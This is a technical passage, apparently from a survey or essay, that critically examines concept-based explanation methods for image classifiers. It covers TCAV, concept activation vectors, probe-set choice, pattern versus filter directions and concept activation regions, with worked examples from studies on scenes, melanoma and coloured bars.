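Räz uses an undemanding theory on which having a concept means having certain abilities, and thinks that networks learn some real relations between concepts. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more cautious. He takes a concept to be a fairly stable mental representation that its owner can revise, combine with others and use in new situations. He cites the parrot Alex, who could say in what respect two objects were the same or different, even when the objects and colours were new to the test.

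Boge thinks deep networks have functional concept proxies instead. A structure in a network is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as the concept in all of those tasks but not in some task outside the set. For example, researchers found units in an image-generating network that matched trees. As they switched off more of these units, the network produced pictures with fewer trees. For the task of drawing scenes, the units did what a concept of trees would do.

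Boge argues from the network's mistakes that such units are only proxies. The same researchers found units that produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, and they improved the pictures by switching these units off. A person who knows what a bedroom is would not learn that smudges belong in it, so Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels. This is not very strong evidence about the units for beds or trees, because the improvement suggests that the smudges were a separate fault.

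Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network fails, are more directly relevant to classifiers. In a well-known case, GoogLeNet, one of the networks in which Kim and colleagues tested stripes and zebras, classified a photograph as a panda. After researchers added noise too faint for a person to notice, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with even higher confidence. Boge also cites tests with simulated snow, in which heavier snowfall did not generally cause more errors, although it hides more of the object from a person.

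Boge finds it strained to reply that the network merely has concepts that are alien to people. He compares the network to a police officer who fails to recognise a wanted man wearing a little make-up. Nobody would explain that failure by saying the officer has unusual concepts. In several experiments, however, people could predict which wrong label a network would give to an altered image, which is some evidence that the errors are less alien than they look. Boge answers that those experiments covered only a selected subset of such images.

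Even if a network has only a proxy for stripes, its prediction can be grounded in stripes in the sense that the stripes in the picture affect the output, by whatever internal route. Stripes on the animal produce alternating bands of pixels, the bands activate the proxy, and the proxy raises the zebra logit. The grass under the zebra is not part of this chain, because changing the stripes doesn't change the grass. A stronger definition of "grounded" would require the network to have the concept and apply it, but it is less useful here because none of these classifiers would ever meet it.

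A classifier that relies on a proxy can therefore still be grounded in the concept, but only for inputs on which the proxy tracks the concept. Suppose a proxy for stripes responds to narrow bands. It will respond to a whole zebra but miss a close-up where one stripe fills a quarter of the frame. The claim "this classifier's zebra predictions are grounded in stripes" then holds for photographs of whole zebras but not for close-ups. Anyone who makes the claim should say which pictures it covers, and they will not find this limit with a probe set that has no close-ups.

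Some proxies may also stand for features that people have no concept of. Boge describes SciNet, a network that learned to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum. Of the three units in its narrowest layer, one tracked the pendulum's damping, another tracked the strength of the restoring force, and the third was barely active. The researchers could easily identify what the units tracked because they already knew which quantities to plot the activations against. Nobody could have collected examples of an unfamiliar quantity, and the same difficulty affects the search for unknown shortcuts.

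### One network, two probe sets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept a network fixed and changed only the probe set. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both come from the Broden collection and have labels for objects and their parts.

The explanations changed with the probe set for all three methods tested. A simple model that predicts the network's output from concept labels explained "hockey arena" with grandstand, goal and ice rink when fitted on ADE20k, but with plaything and road when fitted on Pascal. For "corn field", the most important concepts were field and plant with ADE20k, but tyre, sky and dog with Pascal. These are bad lots in van Fraassen's sense, at least where one probe set has few or no good examples of the concept that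 matters.

Network dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on which collection it used. Unit 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Unit 435 was labelled "runway" with one and "airplane" with the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues count this second pair among the similar labels, and runways and aeroplanes do occur together. But Räz's problem applies here too, because anyone who wants to know what a prediction depends on needs to know whether the unit responds to runways or to aeroplanes.

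The TCAV comparison covered 32 concepts, each with one CAV from ADE20k and one from Pascal. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The two CAVs for the same concept had an average similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock". Yet the CAVs separated their own examples well, averaging 92 on ADE20k and 88 on Pascal, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

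Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the collections contain different mixes of images. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. That is plausible, but the low similarity could also come from sampling. In a layer with hundreds of activations, many different boundaries can separate the same two sets of pictures, and which one a linear classifier learns can depend on small chance differences in the sample. Comparing CAVs from two halves of a single collection would show how much of the difference is due to sampling. The result also concerns vectors, not TCAV scores, and a prediction can have positive sensitivity to two vectors at right angles. The result does show that two CAVs with high accuracy and the same name are not necessarily interchangeable.

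They recommend a probe set whose images resemble the network's training data. This avoids testing the network on pictures unlike any it has learned from, but it has a drawback they do not discuss. Such a probe set will also tend to reproduce the training data's correlations, which will tilt the CAV as they did with the lopsided bars. The recommendation is also hard to follow, as they admit, because few large collections have concept labels.

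Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that Broden's concepts are typically harder for models to learn than the scenes they are used to explain. This affects which concepts are worth testing, because a network is unlikely to recognise a bedroom by first detecting a bed if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. After an adjustment to make rare and common concepts and scenes comparable, the median score was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes. One explanation method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3, using toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6). People do not recognise such concepts reliably either. Participants asked to mark which of 8 listed concepts appeared in a photograph found 72 percent of those present, and with 32 listed concepts they found 57 percent.

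Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, though ease of learning does not make it correct. This argument is somewhat weaker if a network uses a proxy for a concept. For example, a network might use white curved surfaces to help recognize bathrooms without being able to tell toilets from washbasins, although "toilet" would then be the wrong name for the feature it uses.

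### Concepts for diagnosing melanoma

Misnaming a concept has more serious consequences in medicine. Nicolson and colleagues re-examined an earlier use of CAVs in skin-cancer diagnosis. The original images were not public, so they trained a similar network, which distinguished melanoma from other lesions well (0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then computed CAVs for 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, from expert-labelled images. They added three concepts that should not affect a diagnosis: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They used 70 images of the concept for each CAV.

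| Concepts | Comparison pictures | Accuracy of the CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Random | 50–65% |
| Clinical | Experts' label is "absent" | 60–75% |
| Rulers, dark corners, dark borders | Random | 80–90% |

An accuracy of 50 percent is no better than chance, so with random comparison pictures some of the clinical CAVs represented almost nothing. Switching to pictures in which the experts had marked the feature as absent raised the accuracy, but it also changed what the CAVs represented. The CAV for regular blood vessels then had a zero or negative similarity to every other CAV except the one for irregular blood vessels, to which its similarity was 0.11. Although 0.11 is low, opposites should be the least alike. This pattern did not appear with random comparison pictures.

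Nicolson and colleagues think the shared comparison set is responsible, and the arithmetic of averages supports this explanation. Both CAVs start from "no vessels visible", and one points to "regular vessels" while the other points to "irregular vessels", so both include the step from no vessels to some vessels. An analyst interested in regularity could remove that step by using a relative CAV, which separates regular from irregular vessels.

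These problems were not visible in the TCAV scores. The irregular clinical features mostly scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. The scores were also much the same whichever comparison set Nicolson and colleagues used, despite the difference in accuracy. An analyst who saw only the scores could have reported that the network reasons like a dermatologist. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

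The CAV for dark borders drew mainly on activations from the top of the image, which suggested that its concept pictures represented "dark border at the top". Randomly flipping the concept pictures improved the accuracy of the CAVs for all three non-clinical concepts and made more of their scores significant. But the ruler still seemed to raise the melanoma logit in one layer and lower it in another, even though the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point.

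### Choosing the comparison pictures

Researchers do not agree on what to compare a concept with. Wenkmann and Garreau draw random images from the training data, mainly because these are easy to get. *ConEx* (2026), a method that produces saliency maps for concepts, uses examples of the other concepts. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) compares "blue" with pure noise in one experiment, so the vector may also contain features that separate other images from noise.

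Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary". They show that when the CAV is the difference between the concept and non-concept averages, moving the non-concept average changes it as much as moving the concept average does. They also prove that another recent way of computing CAVs gives the same direction when the two sets are equally large, and that a common type of linear regression comes close to that direction when it strongly penalises large weights.

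In the toy layer from the zebra example, the striped pictures average (4, 5) throughout, and the three zebra photographs keep their gradients of (2, −1), (0.5, −1) and (1, 0).

| Average of the comparison pictures | CAV for "striped" | Sensitivities | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4, −0.5, 0.6 | 2/3 |
| (1, 9) | (0.6, −0.8) | 2.0, 1.1, 0.6 | 1 |
| (7, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −2.0, −1.1, −0.6 | 0 |

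Every row uses the same network, zebras and striped pictures. Changing only the comparison pictures moves the score from one extreme to the other.

Schnoor and colleagues use this to attack a real network that sorts small images into ten classes. They choose a sign for each class and search for a CAV that puts as few of that class's images as possible on the side with that sign. Different choices of signs shifted the distribution of sensitivities and therefore the TCAV scores. The attack, which they present as a worst case, operates on activations inside the network, so it does not show that an analyst could find ordinary photographs by chance that have an equally large effect. However, the melanoma study shows that an honest change of comparison set can alter what a CAV represents.

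The weights in the aeroplane example suggest a way to keep an unwanted property out of the CAV, which is to make it equally common in both sets. This is the reason for taking both sets from one class, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* adds that each set must represent the class as a whole. If the zebra photographs with a watermark mostly show grass and those without one mostly show sand, the CAV for "watermark" will include grass. This precaution is hardly possible for stripes, because there are almost no zebras without them.

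Repeating the test with new random pictures does not solve the problem. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures, and they found the same in experiments on images, text and tables. But if the pictures come from a different pool, the CAV approaches a different vector, with equally little variance.

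The score can remain unstable even with one pool. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the score's variance often stopped falling as they added random pictures, because some photographs have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV reverses the sign. They recommend averaging the scores of many runs with a modest number of random pictures each. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, recommend using all the pictures for a single CAV and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about half. Both proposals reduce the noise in the score for a given pool, but the analyst still has to choose the pool.

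## Whether the learned direction isolates the concept

Even if stripes are all the striped pictures have in common, the argument for grounding still requires its second premise, that the direction learned from these pictures isolates stripes from whatever else the layer represents. Whether it does depends partly on how the analyst computes the direction and partly on whether the layer has a single direction for stripes at all.

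### Separating two groups and describing their difference

A layer might have two activations, one that rises with both stripes and brightness and another that rises only with brightness. To tell striped pictures from plain ones, a linear classifier does best to subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels the brightness and leaves the stripes. Its CAV therefore points along (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture without changing its brightness raises only the first activation, so it moves the activations along (1, 0) rather than along the CAV.

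If the zebra logit depends only on brightness, its gradient is (0, 1). The sensitivity along the classifier's CAV is then −0.71 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 0, which people usually read as a strong negative effect of stripes. The sensitivity along (1, 0) is 0, which is correct because the logit doesn't depend on stripes.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the first kind of direction a filter and the second a pattern. Write a for the activations of a picture and t for its label, which is +1 with the concept and −1 without it. The two methods fit opposite equations:

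Filter: choose w and b so that w · a + b is as close as possible to t

Pattern: choose p and b so that t p + b is as close as possible to a

The filter predicts the label from the activations, and the pattern predicts the activations from the label. With squared errors, the pattern is

p = cov(a, t) / var(t)

which, for a concept that is either present or absent, points the same way as the difference between the two groups' average activations, m₊ − m₋. Without a penalty on large weights, the filter points along

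w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (m₊ − m₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the groups, which records how they vary together among pictures with the same label. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ produces the subtraction in the brightness example.

Pahde and colleagues prove that noise unrelated to the concept leaves the pattern unchanged on average. They also show that multiplying one activation by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the pattern by 1,000, as it should, but divides its entry in a logistic-regression CAV by 1,000.

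To compare the methods in real networks, they needed to know the true direction, so they made pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped the parts of the computer-generated birds in FunnyBirds. Subtracting the activations for one picture from those for its partner gave the true direction for that pair. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the pattern CAVs were closer to the true directions for all three datasets. The support vector machine was more accurate at telling the two groups apart on held-out pictures, which is the usual check on a CAV, even though its direction was less faithful.

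The choice between pattern CAVs and filters also affected TCAV scores. Pahde and colleagues gave each of ten bird classes one defining part, such as a particular yellow beak, and chose the other parts at random, so the network had to use the defining part. They measured how far each class's score for that part was from 0.5. In VGG16 and a second network, EfficientNet-B0, the pattern CAVs reached the maximum distance and the filters did not, although most filters were over 90 percent accurate on unseen pictures. This measure is generous because a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1.

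In a third network, ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. Pahde and colleagues suggest that noise matters less in this network because it spreads its response to a concept over the whole picture. A simpler explanation may be that the activations came from the last block, after which a ResNet only averages them and takes a weighted sum. Any vector, even a random one, would then have reached the maximum, as in the extreme case that Nicolson and colleagues describe.

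### When the distraction is correlated with the concept

The birds' other parts were random, so they were noise in the sense that the proofs require. A property that tends to accompany the concept doesn't meet that requirement, as with orientation in the lopsided set of 200 bars. If orientation and colour are each coded as +1 or −1, the difference between the red and green averages in that set is (1.6, 2), which gives the same pattern CAV as before, (0.62, 0.78). The classifier that uses only orientation has a gradient of (1, 0), so its TCAV score for "red" is again 1.0.

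A filter does better here, but only when the layer represents colour very precisely. Within each colour group, orientation averages 0.8 or −0.8 and has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the colour activation has added noise with variance s², the filter is therefore proportional to (1.6/0.36, 2/s²), or (4.44, 2/s²).

| Noise variance s² | Filter at length 1 | Sensitivity to "red" | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
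| 0.01 | (0.02, 1.00) | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 0.36 | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 1 | (0.91, 0.41) | 0.91 | 1.0 |

With no noise, colour separates the groups perfectly and the filter is (0, 1). With any noise, orientation helps the linear classifier guess the colour, so orientation gets a positive weight. An analyst would see a warning in the size of the sensitivity in the first row, but the TCAV score depends only on its sign. Like noise, a penalty on large weights, which many implementations include, spreads the weight over both activations. It makes the score 1.0 even when s² is zero.

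The filter is closer to pure colour than the pattern is when the noise variance is below 0.36, and the pattern is closer when it is above 0.36. Neither method is safe in general, because both use whatever distinguishes the two sets of pictures. The result also doesn't depend on the later layers being simple. If they respond nonlinearly to orientation, the gradient becomes (g, 0), where g varies from bar to bar, and the score stays at 1.0 as long as g is positive.

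With a balanced probe set, both methods give (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 0. The TCAV score is then also 0, because no sensitivity is greater than zero. An analyst who followed the usual reading would report a strong negative effect, even though the colour has no effect.

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues looked for entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also carries information about another. They used networks trained on Elements, a dataset of artificial images that each show four shapes. In the simple version, each shape is red, green or blue, has one of four outlines, and is striped, spotted or solid. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", and an image can belong to several. Three versions of the training data differed in how strongly red was correlated with triangles.

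| Version | Rule | Similarity of the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every combination is equally likely | Not positive |
| 2 | Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| 3 | All red shapes are triangles, and all triangles are red | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

Colour is irrelevant to whether a shape is a striped triangle. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high for that class in several layers. In the second, "red" also scored high.

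Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading. They argue that the network was unlikely to be using red, because 2,374 of the 5,000 test images contained a striped triangle and it misclassified none of them. This shows that red was not necessary, since the network also recognised green and blue striped triangles, but red could still have affected its output. For example, a classifier could start at −5, add 10 for a striped triangle and 7 for a striped red shape, and answer yes when the total is positive. It would give 5 for a blue striped triangle, 12 for a red one and −5 for a blue striped circle, all of which are correct. It would wrongly answer yes for a red striped circle, which totals 2, but the second version contains no red circles, so on these images it makes no more errors than a classifier that ignores colour.

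Such a classifier would be reasonable, because in the second version every red shape is a triangle. A better test, which needs no new kind of image, would compare the average logit for images whose only striped triangle is red with the average for images whose only striped triangle is blue. If the averages are the same, the network probably doesn't use red for this class. If the average is higher for red, the score for "red" was at least partly right.

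The rise in similarity is also weaker evidence about the network than it seems. Each probe picture for "red" contains four red shapes, all of kinds that occur in the dataset. In the second version of the dataset, these can only be red triangles. In the third, the pictures for "red" and "triangle" show the same kinds of shape, so their CAVs could hardly differ, whatever the network had learned. Adding red circles and blue triangles to the probe set would have shown whether training had merged the two concepts inside the network.

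CAVs for different colours often had negative similarity, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network encodes mutually exclusive concepts in opposing directions. Averaging can produce this result without any such encoding. Suppose a layer has separate activations for red, green and blue. Subtracting the average activations for an even mixture of colours from those for red pictures gives a CAV proportional to (2, −1, −1), and doing the same for blue pictures gives (−1, −1, 2). The cosine similarity of these CAVs is −0.5, although the network represents red and blue at right angles. Nicolson and colleagues are right, however, that a CAV for "red" also means "not blue and not green".

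A CAV can encode location in the same way, which is sometimes useful. In a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", CAVs made from pictures with stripes on the left scored high, while those made from pictures with stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random CAVs.

### Forcing the directions apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found entanglement in pattern CAVs too. They used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes. Beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, and their CAVs point in similar directions. The proposed remedy is to fit all the CAVs together and penalise any similarity between them:

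total loss = error of the patterns + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is a CAV, so CCᵀ contains the similarities between all pairs, and I is what CCᵀ would equal if all the CAVs were perpendicular to each other. The penalty has weight α. If α is too large, the CAVs become perpendicular but no longer represent anything. At moderate values, they became almost perfectly perpendicular and, overall, still ranked pictures with a concept above pictures without it nearly as well as before. The ranking improved for some concepts, such as "pale skin", and worsened for others, such as "young".

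The new CAVs also affected other concepts less. When Erogullari and colleagues steered an image-generating network along the ordinary CAV for "necktie", the network added moustaches and glasses as well as ties. Steering along the perpendicular CAV added the tie and changed the rest of the image much less. They also trained a blond-hair classifier on photographs in which a timestamp often accompanied blond hair and a white box often accompanied the timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations reduced accuracy on clean photographs. Removing the perpendicular direction did not cause the same loss, and it made the classifier more robust to timestamps.

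For the lopsided bars, this remedy recovers the true directions exactly. The pattern CAVs are (0.62, 0.78) for "red" and (0.78, 0.62) for "horizontal", with a similarity of 0.98. Turning them away from each other by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives (0, 1) for "red" and (1, 0) for "horizontal".

Making the two CAVs perpendicular works because the true directions were already perpendicular, but they may not be in other networks. Suppose making a shape red moves the activations by (0, 1), making it a triangle moves them by (0.6, 0.8), and the logit's gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Making a shape red then raises the logit by 0.8. A balanced probe set gives the correct CAV for "red", (0, 1), and the correct sensitivity. If the analyst keeps the triangle vector and rotates the "red" vector until the two are perpendicular, the CAV for "red" becomes (−0.8, 0.6) and the sensitivity falls to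 0, even though making a shape red still raises the logit.

Two CAVs can therefore be similar because of the probe set or because of the network. The analyst should remove similarity that comes from the probe set but keep similarity that comes from the network, since it is part of what the analyst wants to know.

### Different answers from different layers

An analyst can compute a CAV for stripes in any layer. Let F be the computation that leads from an earlier layer to a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs v₁ and v₂ in these two layers consistent if

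F(a + v₁) = F(a) + v₂

for every possible list of activations a. Pushing along v₁ in the earlier layer would then always have the same result as pushing along v₂ in the later one. Differentiating both sides shows that F must have the same slopes at a and at a + v₁. They prove that this is possible only if F is a linear function plus one that repeats itself with period v₁.

A fixed change before a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can't always be matched by a fixed change after it. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to −0.5 raises it by only 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 doesn't change it. In a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, the CAVs for "striped" in neighbouring layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but even a vector that Nicolson and colleagues optimised to match could not remove the discrepancy.

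As a result, TCAV scores can differ between layers. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, though linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93 percent accuracy in both. In the ResNet-50, "striped" seemed to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no influence in earlier ones.

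Changing the stripes in a given photograph has only one effect on the tiger logit, whichever layer an analyst examines. If CAVs from two layers give opposite signs for the same photographs, at least one of them does not describe that effect. This is true even if the layers represent different components of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues speculate.

To see how common disagreement is, they computed a consistency score for each pair of concept and class:

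consistency = |2 × (share of layers scoring above the random average − 0.5)|

The score is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the random average and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for Elements, which corresponds to about 92 percent of layers being on the majority side, and 0.868 for a selection of 16 concepts and 6 classes in the ResNet-50. If coin tosses decided each layer's side, the mean for four layers would be 0.375. Even splits were rare, at 5.5 percent of pairs for Elements and 2.1 percent for the ResNet-50. Scores of 0.5 or less, which mean that at most three quarters of the layers were on the same side, made up 23 and 14 percent.

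Testing several layers, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, can therefore expose a bad CAV. Agreement between layers is weaker evidence that a CAV is good, because every layer's CAV is trained on the same pictures. If several layers of the bar classifier represented both orientation and colour, the lopsided bars could give a score of 1.0 for "red" in all of them.

### Sampling error

Some of the variation in CAVs is sampling error. Wenkmann and Garreau describe how an analyst might get a score of 0.7 from one draw of random pictures and 0.5 from the next. Using more random pictures brings the CAV closer to a limiting vector, but their proof doesn't show that this vector is the concept's own direction.

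As more bars are drawn in the lopsided proportions, the pattern CAV for "red" approaches (0.62, 0.78), and the score is 1.0 in practically every run. This score is stable but wrong. If the bars are instead drawn at random from a balanced population, the CAV is nearly correct, with a first entry slightly above zero in about half the runs and slightly below it in the others. All bars have the same sensitivity, so the score is either 1 or 0, depending on that entry's sign. The score's variance is about 0.25 however many bars each run uses, because a larger sample shrinks the first entry without making its sign more consistent.

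Averaging over runs helps with the second kind of score. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of independent runs. In the balanced example, the average is 0.5, which is correct for a concept with no effect, and 100 runs would reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05. If the goal is a stable CAV rather than a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend making each run as large as possible.

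### Concepts as regions

A further objection is that a concept may not correspond to any single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with a classifier of tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network has to keep the four classes apart, but nobody trained it to keep striped animals on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the classes could lie at the corners of a square:

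| Animal | Activations | Striped |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | No |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | No |

A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear last layer can recognise every class, but no line separates the striped animals from the others. The striped and unstriped groups both average (0, 0), so the pattern CAV has length zero. If adding stripes makes a lion more like a tiger and a cow more like a zebra, then adding them raises the second activation for the lion and lowers it for the cow.

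Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one. They assume only that when two inputs have similar activations, the concept tends to be present in both or absent from both. They use a support vector machine with a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are, to find the regions where examples of the concept predominate. Together, these regions form the concept activation region. In networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, these regions classified unseen examples of a concept more accurately than flat boundaries did, especially in later layers.

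Their replacement for the TCAV score, the TCAR score, is the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the region. They correlated both scores with the share of each class's examples that show the concept according to human labels.

| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

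In one case, TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings, which they do not have. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV does.

TCAR scores do correlate more closely than TCAV scores with the share of a class's pictures that show a concept, but that share is a fact about the pictures. TCAR uses neither gradients nor logits, so scrambling every layer after the chosen one would leave each TCAR score the same, even if the network then misclassified everything. For the bar classifier, an accurate region for "red" gives the class "horizontal" a score of 0.9, because 90 percent of the horizontal bars are red. That score is correct, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses colour. TCAV is supposed to measure the logit's response to a concept, so its lower correlation with the share of pictures that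 show the concept is not in itself a fault.

The same limit applies to a network that Crabbé and van der Schaar trained to predict deaths from prostate cancer. They could read doctors' five-step grade from its activations with at least 90 percent accuracy, and they took this as a sign that the network had discovered the grading system. But the grade is a simple function of two scores that the network receives as inputs, so one can recover it from any layer that preserves those scores well enough, whether or not later layers use the grade.

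Regions could still improve a sensitivity test if each photograph had its own direction, pointing towards the nearest part of the region. In the four-animal example, this would push the lion towards the tiger and the cow towards the zebra, and the gradient would again measure how the push affects the logit. A balanced probe set would be just as important, because a curved boundary also depends on whatever distinguishes the two sets of pictures.

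## High scores for concepts the classifier ignores

So far, the classifier that ignores colour has been a hypothetical example with two activations. Goyal and colleagues trained real networks on images of coloured bars and compared the TCAV scores with the true effect of colour. Their comparison bears on the third premise, that a small move along the CAV changes the logit in the same way as a change in the picture. If that holds, a network whose output stays the same when the bars are repainted should score near 0.5 for "red". A mislabelled or tilted CAV could also cause a mismatch between the score and the true effect, so a mismatch doesn't show which premise failed.

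### Bars, bathrooms and digits

Each image in the bars dataset shows one horizontal or vertical bar. Goyal and colleagues trained networks with three fully connected layers to classify the bar's orientation, varying the share of red bars in each class from one network to the next. To obtain the true CaCE, they switched the bar in every test image to the other colour, kept its position and width, and averaged the change in the network's output.

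Goyal and colleagues did the same with photographs by pasting an object into scenes, always at the same size and in the same place, so they could produce any scene with or without it. A network already trained on 365 kinds of scene had to distinguish bathrooms from showers. They chose these classes because they are easy to confuse, and with more distinct classes the networks learned to ignore the object.

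| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True CaCE | ConExp | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% of horizontal, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red | 99% of horizontal, 50% of vertical | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Red | 98% of horizontal, 2% of vertical | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Red | 99% of horizontal, 1% of vertical | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
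| Pasted object | 99% of bathrooms, 50% of showers | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 95% of bathrooms, 5% of showers | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Pasted object | 99% of bathrooms, 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

ConExp, the comparison without intervention, is 0.21 in the first row. Orientation alone would produce about the same score, because 60 percent of the red bars and 40 percent of the green bars are horizontal.

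For coloured digits, Goyal and colleagues gave each digit its own typical colour and let individual images scatter around it. A narrow scatter ties colour closely to the digit. As they widened it from 0.02 to 0.05, the true effect of colour fell from 0.094 to 0.058 and the TCAV score from 0.160 to 0.117. The effect here is the average absolute change in probability over ten classes. It can't exceed 0.2, which it reaches when one class loses all its probability to another. (The pattern for blond hair in photographs of faces was similar, but there the reference values came from a generative model.)

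### Comparing a share with an average

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV tends to overestimate the importance of a concept. Most rows of the table don't show this, because TCAV measures the share of upward slopes, while CaCE measures an average change in probability. The same network can correctly have a TCAV score of 1.00 and a CaCE of 0.58.

A score of 0.5 is neutral. The pasted object had a true effect of 0.13 in the 60/40 mixture, so a score above 0.5 correctly indicates a positive effect, and 0.72 is less than halfway from neutral to the maximum of 1.

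That leaves the 60/40 bars, where the effect was 0.00 and the score 0.76. Even these results can be consistent, because Goyal and colleagues measured the effect on probabilities, whereas concept sensitivity concerns logits. If red paint raises a logit from 7 to 8, the probability rises from 0.9991 to 0.9997, a difference that rounds to 0.00. A very confident network could therefore respond to colour in its logits and still have a CaCE of 0.00. Recording the logits before and after repainting would show whether this network did.

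The scale of the scores is also somewhat uncertain. Goyal and colleagues report a TCAV score of zero for a balanced set of bars and take it to mean that colour plays no part. By the usual formula, zero means that moving towards the colour concept raises the logit for none of the images. They may have set scores that failed the significance test to zero, but they don't explain this. Their scores for coloured digits are all below 0.2, which by the usual formula would mean that colour lowers the logit in most images, so these scores probably use yet another scale.

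When 90 percent of the horizontal bars and 10 percent of the vertical ones were red, the network learned, given enough training data, to ignore colour. Its CaCE was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0. The network trained on the 99/50 mixture, whose output changed by 0.39 with the colour, scored only 0.96. The TCAV scores in the table mostly rise with the true effect, but so does the correlation between concept and class, so those scores alone don't show which of the two TCAV measures. In this comparison, the network that ignores colour has the stronger correlation in its training data, and it gets the higher score. ConExp would also rank the two networks in the wrong order, with about 0.80 for the one that ignores colour and 0.69 for the other.

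TCAV counts the signs of a network's sensitivities to a concept and was never meant to rank networks by the size of an effect. An analyst therefore can't tell from a score of 1.0 whether a network relies on colour or hardly responds to it.

Goyal and colleagues write that this happened "probably because TCAV is fooled" by the correlation, but they didn't check by recomputing the CAV from balanced pictures. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, omit the "probably" and present the high score as a consequence of confounding.

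### Captions and dogs

Kim and colleagues had earlier run their own controlled experiment, and TCAV did well in it. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to recognise the object, read the word, or do both. They trained four networks, each with a different noise level, which set how often a random word replaced the correct one. At 0, every cab carried the word "cab", and at 0.3, three captions in ten were random.

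They then tested each network on photographs without captions and used its accuracy as an approximate ground truth. They concluded that a network relied on the picture if its accuracy stayed high, and on the caption if its accuracy dropped.

For cabs, accuracy suggested that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and TCAV also gave the picture a higher score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. Saliency maps were much less helpful. Fifty people who looked at maps from two of the networks identified the more important concept 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

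The ground truth is only approximate because accuracy without captions shows whether the picture is enough to classify the image, but doesn't show whether the caption affects the prediction. A network that uses both the picture and the caption could recognise every cab without a caption and still change its answer when a cab is captioned "cucumber". Testing with mismatched captions would have measured that effect directly.

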